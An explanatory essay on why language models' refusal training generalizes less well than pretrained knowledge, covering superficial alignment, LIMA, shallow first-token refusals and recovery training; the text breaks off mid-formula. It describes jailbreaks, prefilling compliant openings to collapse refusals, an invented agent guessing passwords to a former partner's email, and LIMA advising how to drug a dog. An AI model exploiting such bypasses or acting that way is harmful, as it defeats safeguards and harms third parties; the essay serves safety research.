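# Why Post-Trained Behavior Might Generalize Less Broadly Than Pretrained Knowledge

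## Pretrained knowledge, post-trained behavior and five explanations of the gap

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. In the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text, and in doing so learns a great deal about the world, including what people consider right and wrong. Later stages shape how the model acts, for example whether it refuses to help someone build a weapon. The knowledge from the first stage seems to generalize more broadly than the behavior trained later. A model can usually explain what is wrong with a harmful request in any setting, but the refusals that developers train into it often fail in unfamiliar settings.

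Researchers disagree about why post-trained behavior might generalize less broadly than pretrained knowledge, and what developers should do depends on the cause. If they have too few examples of refusals, they can collect more, but this would be wasted effort if the new examples come from the same kind of conversation as all the existing ones. The problem might also be how training changes the model's internals, in which case better examples may not be enough.

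### How developers train a language model

The first stage is pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the task as predicting what comes next, given the start of a document such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every position it assigns a probability p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) to the token that actually follows. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average of −log p over a very large body of text.

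Developers pretrain models to predict text mainly because, as Marks and colleagues point out, predicting text well requires knowledge. A model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, without knowing how to multiply. In another of their examples, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, a model must represent what each of them wants and believes, and probably also why a lukewarm reference from David would be a small betrayal. But training on prediction doesn't reward loyalty, so a model that predicts text well will write a treacherous David as readily as an honest one.

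A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It can already serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue with a helpful assistant (an early version of such a prompt put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question). Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model acts. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its weights to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

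Developers set out the values and traits they want in their models in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution, which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). Value-appropriate behavior means acting in line with those values, for example by refusing to help cause harm or declining to deceive. Training for it can be a separate part of post-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers trained one model on data about the principles it should follow and another for general ability, then combined the two through distillation, in which a model learns to match its teachers.

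Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically one with more specialized data than pretraining and more data than post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports hearsay that the term came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Midtraining data often consist of mathematics and code, but developers can also use midtraining to influence a model's values by training it on selected documents about how an AI system should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this alignment midtraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the name synthetic document fine-tuning for a form of it in which a language model writes the documents.

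*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the relative size of each training stage, and its release includes the data and intermediate models from the entire pipeline. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion, less than 2% of that, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the model for long documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning. For the larger of the two models, everything before post-training took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings, and covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

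The balance between pretraining and post-training is shifting. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, notes that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025. The total volume of post-training is a poor guide to how much of that growth went into safety.

### From one setting to another

A model generalizes when it does well on cases that its training did not include. The standard theory assumes that these new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which means roughly the same mix of situations in the same proportions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives everyday examples where this assumption fails, such as when a medical model is used at a different hospital or a language model is given new prompt styles and tools. Such a difference between training and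 use is called a distribution shift, and a situation unlike the training data is called out of distribution.

Suppose a user asks a model in chat to get into a former partner's email account. The model declines and explains that reading someone's mail without consent invades their privacy and could help a stalker. The user then gives the same model a web browser and repeats the request. This is an agentic setting, where the model acts through tools, often over many steps, instead of only writing replies. The model opens the login page and starts guessing passwords. If asked what might be wrong with this, it gives the same explanation it gave in chat, so its knowledge has carried over to the new setting even though its refusal has not.

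The example is invented, but it has real counterparts. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tests a physical version, in which a model receives a dangerous instruction either in a text chat or while it controls a robot.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X), the correct output Y for a given input X, stays the same. In semantic shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. Moving the email request from chat to browser is covariate shift, since the model should decline in both places. A new law that made a previously lawful request unlawful would be semantic shift, and we could hardly blame a model for missing a law passed after its training.

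The cost of a shift has a simple expression. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and R the expected error of a model f. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f),

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. If the model wrongly complies with 2% of harmful requests in chat and 40% in the browser (invented numbers), Δ is 38 percentage points. Classical theory explains how a larger sample from P brings performance on the sample closer to performance on P as a whole. It gives no such guarantee about Δ, and so a developer can have excellent test results in chat and still know little about the browser.

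### What the claim compares

For a given setting s, let B(s) be the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and K(s) the share for which it can correctly explain the harm when someone asks. The claim is that, for many settings unlike the post-training data,

B(chat) − B(new) > K(chat) − K(new).

With the numbers above, B falls from 98% to 60%. If K falls only from 97% to 95%, the claim holds for this model and this shift. The claim is comparative, so it can be true even if some post-trained behavior transfers very well and some knowledge transfers badly.

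It also concerns whether one value carries across settings. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues instead use "alignment generalization" to mean how training a model on one value affects its adherence to others. A model might well become more honest after being trained to be kind, yet stop being kind or honest when it is given a browser.

In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave an early statement of the idea in *Jailbroken*, a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. They proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. The other is mismatched generalization, where safety training doesn't extend to a domain in which the model is capable. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the underlying model, and doubted that larger models alone would solve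 the problem. Either reason could explain the email example. The refusal may never have extended to browsers, or it may have extended to them but been outweighed by the pressure to finish the task.

Mismatched generalization is related to two other ideas. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which is a stronger condition than failing to refuse a request. The researcher Nate Soares has argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, though his argument is mainly about future and much more powerful systems.

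Comparing K and B is difficult because they differ in both content and training stage. Explaining a harm is knowledge that comes mostly from pretraining, while declining to cause it is behavior that comes mostly from post-training. If refusals generalize poorly, either difference could be responsible. Behavior might be harder to carry across settings regardless of when a model learns it, or anything learned late might generalize poorly, including facts.

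Separating the two requires less common combinations, and there are studies of both behavior taught early and knowledge taught late. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) teaches safe behavior during pretraining, partly by rewriting unsafe text in a careful, educational style. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies the timing, adding safety data from the very start in one version and only after 60% of a 600-billion-token budget in another. On the knowledge side, Kutasov and colleagues compare teaching a model the contents of Anthropic's Constitution through documents with teaching them through chat dialogues.

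Early and late training usually differ in the amount, variety and format of their data as well as in timing. Liu, Neubig and Xiong observe that post-training datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining datasets and narrower in topic. If an experiment moves safety data earlier and also uses far more of it, we can't tell whether the timing or the quantity caused the result.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

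Most explanations of the gap start from a feature of current post-training. The table lists five explanations, each with a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume and coverage | Developers use too few safety examples, or the examples leave out whole kinds of situation (a coverage gap) | If volume is the problem, more data of the same kind should help in new settings. If coverage is the problem, only new kinds of data should help, such as refusals during tool use |
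| Superficial alignment | Post-training mainly teaches which style or format to use, here that of a chat assistant | Refusal should disappear with the chat format, whatever the topic, and a prompt or a handful of examples in the new format should bring it back |
| First-token concentration | Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply | If a reply is made to open with a few compliant words, refusal should collapse even in ordinary chat. Training on refusals that begin partway through a reply should help |
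| Small weight changes | Post-training moves the weights too little, or in too few directions, to affect behavior everywhere | On the same data, a larger or less restricted update should generalize further. A small update should not be able to change behavior broadly |
| Surface cues | The model learns a shortcut, a rule based on wording or sentence form that happens to fit the training data | Rewording a request, with meaning and setting unchanged, should break the refusal. Harmless requests with the same wording should trigger one |

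The coverage explanation depends on what a model does when its safety data don't cover a situation. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that it falls back on its "pretraining prior", the behavior that pretraining text would lead one to expect from an AI in that situation. A browser session with a goal and a series of obstacles may resemble many texts in which somebody just completes the task. Training on another million refusals in chat would do little to change that expectation.

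Coverage gaps and surface cues are easy to confuse because both involve data that lack something. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests insufficient coverage and underspecified data in separate experiments. Data are underspecified when more than one rule fits them. If every training request to break into an account contains the word "hack", then "decline to break into accounts" and "decline when the word hack appears" fit equally well, and the model may learn either. Tamang and colleagues describe this as a general hazard of learning from correlations. The same problem can arise in the replies. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes apologetic refusals as a common artifact of safety datasets. The model's developers reworded their data to vary the form while keeping the meaning.

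The other explanations overlap in a different way. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the evidence that adaptation is superficial into three groups: a few examples can be enough, as can changes to a few weights, and sometimes a prompt is enough without any training. They take all three as evidence of how little information a pretrained model needs to take on a new task. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) likewise calls several accounts "shallow", including the first-token account and the idea that refusal depends on one direction in the model's internal activations.

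Calling post-trained behavior "shallow" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify the cause, and different causes call for different remedies. A developer who blames the first few tokens would write training examples in which the refusal comes late, while one who blames small weight changes would train harder or lift restrictions on the update, perhaps without changing the examples.

A successful remedy also does not always identify the cause. Suppose developers add refusals in browser sessions to the training data, and the model stops guessing passwords. This result fits the coverage explanation, but it also fits the superficial alignment account, because the new examples teach refusal in a new format, and the shortcut explanation, because they break any link between refusal and the look of a chat window. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary one thing at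 a time, for instance by adding the same number of new chat refusals to a second model's training data, or by rewording the old ones for a third.

A sixth possibility is that improving current training methods would not close the gap. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose that safe behavior may be inherently harder to generalize, because the relation between a task and its safe execution is more complex than the relation between the task and its execution alone. For example, the route to an address depends on the address and the roads, but a safe route also depends on every hazard along the way, and a new address can bring entirely new hazards. If they are right, safe behavior should transfer worse than unsafe behavior even when a model learns both at the same stage, from equally good demonstrations, and copies both equally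 well on the training tasks.

K and B may also not measure comparable things. In the email example, the model explained the harm only after somebody stopped it and asked. The question hinted that something might be wrong, and the model had no such hint before the first password. Sun, Leet and colleagues note a similar complication with robots, where a model can refuse some dangerous instructions only if it recognizes the objects and foresees what may happen to them. A fairer test of knowledge would check whether the model notices the harm unprompted during the task. If knowledge also drops sharply under that test, the gap between K and B shrinks, and some of what looks like a failure of trained behavior is a failure to use knowledge.

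## LIMA: training on a thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim that post-training mainly teaches a style goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion weights, on just 1,000 examples of a prompt and a good reply, without reinforcement learning. The title is short for "Less Is More for Alignment", and by alignment they meant turning a base model into a good assistant in general, which includes refusing harmful requests only as a small part.

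The researchers chose the examples carefully, taking 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, writing 200 themselves, and drawing the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts ranged widely, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant. Altogether the examples contained about 750,000 tokens, compared with the 45 billion used to post-train the Olmo 3 models.

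Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants available in April 2023 on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's reply in the remaining 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52 times as many examples.

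Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already continue a question with a patient expert's answer, a bored teenager's answer, or five more questions. On this view, post-training only teaches the model which of these to produce, and a small set of examples should be enough.

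Two smaller experiments fit the hypothesis. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its responses, but training it on more varied prompts did. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the user within the first three turns. When the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, failures dropped from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are almost certainly too few to teach a model to converse, so LIMA probably already had the ability.

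### Which tokens post-training changes

LIMA is indirect evidence because it shows that a little training is enough, but not what that training changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the changes token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a post-trained model, such as Llama-2-chat, answer a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen.

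Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the post-trained model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The researchers counted only the remaining 7.8% as shifted, and the share was similarly small for two other pairs of models. Shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or expressed caution or refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The facts in an answer mostly came at unshifted positions. For example, in a reply about a dog breed, the base model would also have written "Chihuahua" after an opening like "Thank you for asking! The".

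These counts can easily make post-training look less important than it is. At every position, the base model reads a reply that the post-trained model has written up to that point. Once "I'm sorry, but I cannot" is in place, a base model will usually continue with a refusal, because that is how such texts go on. Nearly all of the refusal then counts as unshifted, although the few shifted tokens decided whether the user got the instructions or not. (Lin and colleagues also found that the two models differ most at the start of a reply, a pattern central to the first-token explanation.)

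### The objection from mathematics

If post-training only selects a style, then performance should level off once the model has the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy A followed a power law in the number of examples D:

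A = a · D^(1/b),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school word problems they estimated a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, and each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. For coding, b was 23.43, so that a doubling adds only 3%, which is not far from the plateau in LIMA. (The formula can't hold indefinitely, of course, because accuracy stops at 100%.)

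In an analysis of the wrong answers, style and formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. This may explain why performance in mathematics kept improving.

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's replies 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, because LIMA's main comparisons also measured which reply someone preferred, although they used human judges and mostly open-ended prompts, where style is a larger part of quality.

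The objection refutes the claim that a few examples saturate performance on every task. It does not show that fine-tuning created the ability to reason, since the extra examples may have made an existing ability more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames the dispute as one between eliciting and creating capabilities, and argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

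### Superficiality as the length of a program

The matter remained unsettled partly because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format" precisely enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed replacing these terms with one quantity, the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough.

Let T be a task, with inputs x drawn from a distribution P and a rule that scores each output. The score of a program π is its average over inputs from P. For grade-school mathematics, this is simply the share of problems it solves. The complexity of the task at performance δ is then

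C(T_δ) = min { length(π) : score(π) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use the weights θ of a language model for free:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(π) : score(π, θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small when θ is a pretrained model. The definition gives no threshold for "small". Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled way to choose one, so they measured the whole trade-off between length and performance.

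No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper bound on the shortest length. The researchers therefore built three kinds of program and measured their size in bits. The first contained a prompt, the second contained training examples for fine-tuning the model before it answered, and the third contained ready-made weight changes. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself and didn't count standard software libraries. Measuring all three kinds in bits puts the three usual arguments for superficiality on the same scale.

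The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems unaided. The largest, Olmo 3 32B, solved 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of about 151 kilobytes.

They then compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. With the random weights Olmo 3 7B had before training, no program they tried solved more than 1.1% of the word problems. After pretraining, the best program solved 67.6%. On a test of following checkable instructions, such as using only lowercase letters, pretraining raised the best result from 26.6% to 68.5%. But the best results after pretraining required fairly long programs, about 625 kilobytes for the word problems and 3 megabytes for the instruction test.

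Post-training raised the best scores further. For SmolLM3, the smaller model, they rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions. Post-training had a larger effect on how long a program needed to be. The post-trained checkpoints hardly improved with programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They point out a confound in their main comparison. Both models' post-training data included training material for these two tests, so the post-trained models had in effect already absorbed part of the program.

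This framework also gives an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. Since δ is part of the definition, a task can be superficial at 70% accuracy and far from superficial at 95%, so slow improvement with more data does not contradict the hypothesis. I find this persuasive as a clarification, but it makes the hypothesis weaker. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights, and it would be odd to call a complete new set of weights a superficial change.

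### Swapping activations between checkpoints

Program length measures how much it takes to change a model, but gives little information about what changes inside it. If the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave a model's representation of a text mostly unchanged and alter how the model uses it to answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions.

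In one task, models judged whether a German text was written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock compared their answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Both were scored with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when the texts are ranked in the wrong order. The probes distinguished human from AI text well, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text. The models' own answers often scored near or below zero, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average.

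On a second task it did the opposite. Asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, the base model of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning it scored 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. Probes had found the right answer in the model's activations both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning led the model to use information it already had.

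To find where fine-tuning had changed the model, Laubrock ran two checkpoints of the same model on the same prompt and replaced some of one checkpoint's activations with the other's. On the authorship task in two models, replacing the middle-layer activations on the text itself did not change the answers, but replacing those on the words after the text, where the question appears, transferred the whole effect of fine-tuning. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

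The results were less clear-cut at lower layers. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the effect on authorship judgments. In another model, OLMo 2, the activations for a negated statement carried up to 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement. Weights in the early layers also mattered, so the change was not confined to the last steps before output. Laubrock calls the results partial support for the hypothesis, but they concern judgments about texts, and a refusal might work differently.

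### Does superficial imply narrow?

Even if the hypothesis is true of refusals, and post-training has merely selected the style of an assistant that refuses, the refusals might still extend far beyond chat. A change can add very little to a model and still apply everywhere. For example, a one-line instruction to answer in French is very superficial, but it can affect every reply on every subject.

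In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote three rules by hand for adjusting a base model's output. The rules make the reply more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. None of them depends on the topic. Compared with a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, the base model won 24.4% of the time with the rules and 2.4% without them (50% would mean equal quality).

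Training on a single kind of task had a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on writing poems from titles, and it then won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests. Training on chess games instead gave a win rate of 2.1%. The poetry-trained model wrote a recipe when asked for one, and wrote verse mainly when a request resembled its training data. The small poetry dataset therefore produced a broad change, following instructions, and a narrow one, writing poetry. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't predict whether refusals would generalize broadly or narrowly.

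Very little material can also make a model cautious across many topics. Lin and colleagues gave base models a prompt with some general instructions and three sample exchanges, one of them about a request for ways to torture a friend. Without any fine-tuning, this raised Llama 2 7B's safety score on 200 harmful or provocative prompts from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5. Llama 2 70B's score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with only one sample exchange, about renewable energy, though the instructions did mention refusing. The test prompts were all chat requests, so the results show breadth across topics but not across settings. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model broadly harmful, is further evidence that a small intervention can have wide effects.

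The program-length measure doesn't support the inference to narrow generalization either. It scores programs on inputs from P, the distribution of the task, while a developer worried about browsers wants to know about behavior on another distribution, Q. Two programs can be equally short and do equally well on P but behave very differently on Q. If anything, shorter programs seem to apply more broadly, since "decline harmful requests" is shorter than "decline harmful requests in chat". But training doesn't necessarily find the shortest program. The extra condition may also add almost no length, because a pretrained model already distinguishes chat transcripts from other text.

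Getting from "superficial" to "narrow" therefore requires two further premises. The first is that the model ties the selected style to features of the training setting, such as a chat format, and drops the style when those features are missing. The second is that the model's behavior without the style is not value-appropriate. The second premise is plausible for base models, given their safety scores above. The first is the crux, and the original wording of the hypothesis almost assumes it, since it refers to formats for "interacting with users" and a model working in a browser interacts mostly with web pages. But whether models actually learn such a condition is an empirical question.

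LIMA's results are mixed on how broadly post-trained behavior generalizes. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 45% of its replies were excellent and 20% failed, about the same as on familiar kinds of prompt. But it had trouble with longer conversations, and training on 30 dialogues quickly repaired this, which suggests that the style it had learned was tied to the format of its training examples.

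A style can also carry over to new settings and do harm there. In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts, each labeled as written by a person or an AI. A control model got the same texts with random labels. The table gives d′ for both models on four kinds of text.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
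| Similar news texts | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The correct labels helped with newspaper articles and textbook summaries, even though different AI systems had written the AI texts there. On chat messages, they made the model worse than chance. Its answers on individual messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores from a probe for AI-written news, and the probe scored the human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages. So the model kept applying a rule it had learned in a setting where the rule no longer worked, which is the kind of failure the surface-cue explanation describes.

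LIMA's refusals are also hard to explain by format alone. Its training data included only 13 examples of declining a harmful request in whole or in part. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. One user was tired of a neighbor's barking dog and planned to slip something into its food. LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. This was an ordinary request for advice, so the assistant's style should have applied, and the reply was polite and well organized. Perhaps 13 examples were too few, or perhaps the model didn't identify drugging someone else's dog as harmful.

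## Refusal training concentrated in the first few output tokens

Lin and colleagues had noticed that a post-trained model differs from its base model mostly at the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in refusals. They argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, so a model that gets past those tokens without refusing behaves much like a base model. They call this shallow safety alignment.

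Suppose a user asks a chat model how to get into a former partner's email account. The model would normally begin with "I can't help with that". But if its reply began with "First, open the login page and", a shallowly aligned model would probably finish the instructions.

### Measuring the change at each position

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let x be a request, y a reply, and y_{<k} the tokens of the reply before position k. At position k, the aligned model (the one with safety training) and the base model each give a probability π to every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence between them is

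D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_{<k}) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_{<k}) / π_base(v | x, y_{<k}) ].

It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and large if the aligned model favors tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

Imagine a vocabulary with only two tokens, "no", which refuses, and "yes", which helps. At the first position after a harmful request, the aligned model gives "no" a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10. With natural logarithms,

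D_1 = 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ 2.16.

Now suppose the reply already consists of nineteen "yes" tokens. At position 20, the aligned model gives "no" a probability of 0.12 and the base model still gives it 0.10. Then

D_20 = 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 · ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.002.

Safety training has changed the model's first choice a great deal and its twentieth hardly at all.

Qi and colleagues measured this on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence between the aligned and base versions was much higher at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens of the reply and faded after position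 30.

Fu and colleagues, however, compared the model with an identical copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt. The pattern was similar even though the copy had no extra training. The start of a reply may be where a model chooses between helping and refusing, whether training or a prompt has made it more cautious.

Qi and colleagues also tested how much safer a base model becomes just from beginning its reply with a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

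| Opening of the reply | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so five words had nearly the same effect on this test as all of the safety training. A developer could therefore do very well on the test by teaching a model a few opening phrases. The aligned models' refusals fit this pattern, as Llama 2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

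### Why training would favor the opening

Refusal training is concentrated in the first few tokens partly because people usually decline a request immediately. Hardly anyone asked to write an example refusal would give two steps of the instructions first, so the data for supervised fine-tuning contain almost no replies that begin to comply and then refuse. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't supply these examples either, because it scores replies that the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

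Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that developers usually penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, in order to keep it useful. In simplified form, training maximizes

reward − β · Σ_k D_k,

where D_k now measures the divergence from the starting model along the model's own replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If changing the first three tokens is enough to turn a harmful reply into a refusal, it earns the full reward. Changing the rest would increase the penalty and gain nothing.

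Early tokens have this much influence because a model chooses each token in light of all the previous ones. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h_1 | x) · π(h_2, h_3, … | x, h_1).

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing the probability of its first token to almost zero, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays close to one. The model then looks safe in ordinary use, but it would still write the rest of the answer if it ever produced the first token.

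*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) measured how readily base models continue a response they have started, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Two Llama base models gave the actual next token a much higher probability, roughly 0.5, after the first few tokens than during them, in both refusals and harmful answers. In supervised fine-tuning, training on a token that the model already gives probability p pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the model learns very little from tokens it was almost certain to write anyway.

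Lyu and colleagues prove that later tokens contribute almost nothing to training if the base model assigns them probabilities close to 1. But a token with a probability of 0.5 still contributes half the maximum. Their measurements therefore help explain why training changes the opening more than the rest of the reply, but not why it would leave the rest nearly unchanged.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a more general proof for training that reduces expected harm. The training signal at position t is the covariance of two quantities. One is the expected harmfulness of the finished reply, given its tokens through t. The other is the score function, the direction in weight space that makes the token at t more likely. Once the earlier tokens have settled whether the reply is harmful, the choice of token at t no longer affects the expected harm, so the covariance is zero.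 If this is the main cause, training for longer with the same objective would not make refusals deeper. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the concentration to the structure of the training objective, and finds it in both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences.

### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy is to train on the missing examples. Each recovery example contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which often interrupts a sentence. In the email case, the reply might be "First, open the login page and I cannot help with this." The model trains only on the refusal, not on the harmful tokens before it. The researchers set k to zero half the time and otherwise chose it at random between 1 and 100. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with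 ordinary requests to preserve its other behavior.

They then had both versions continue replies that already contained the start of a harmful answer. The table shows how often the continuation was harmful.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, as intended, and made several known ways of bypassing refusals less effective. General quality fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

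The second remedy protects the opening instead of deepening the refusal. It is meant for later fine-tuning, when somebody adapts an aligned model to another task, which can weaken refusals even if the new data are harmless. The loss on a reply y is

L = − Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log [ π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ] ),

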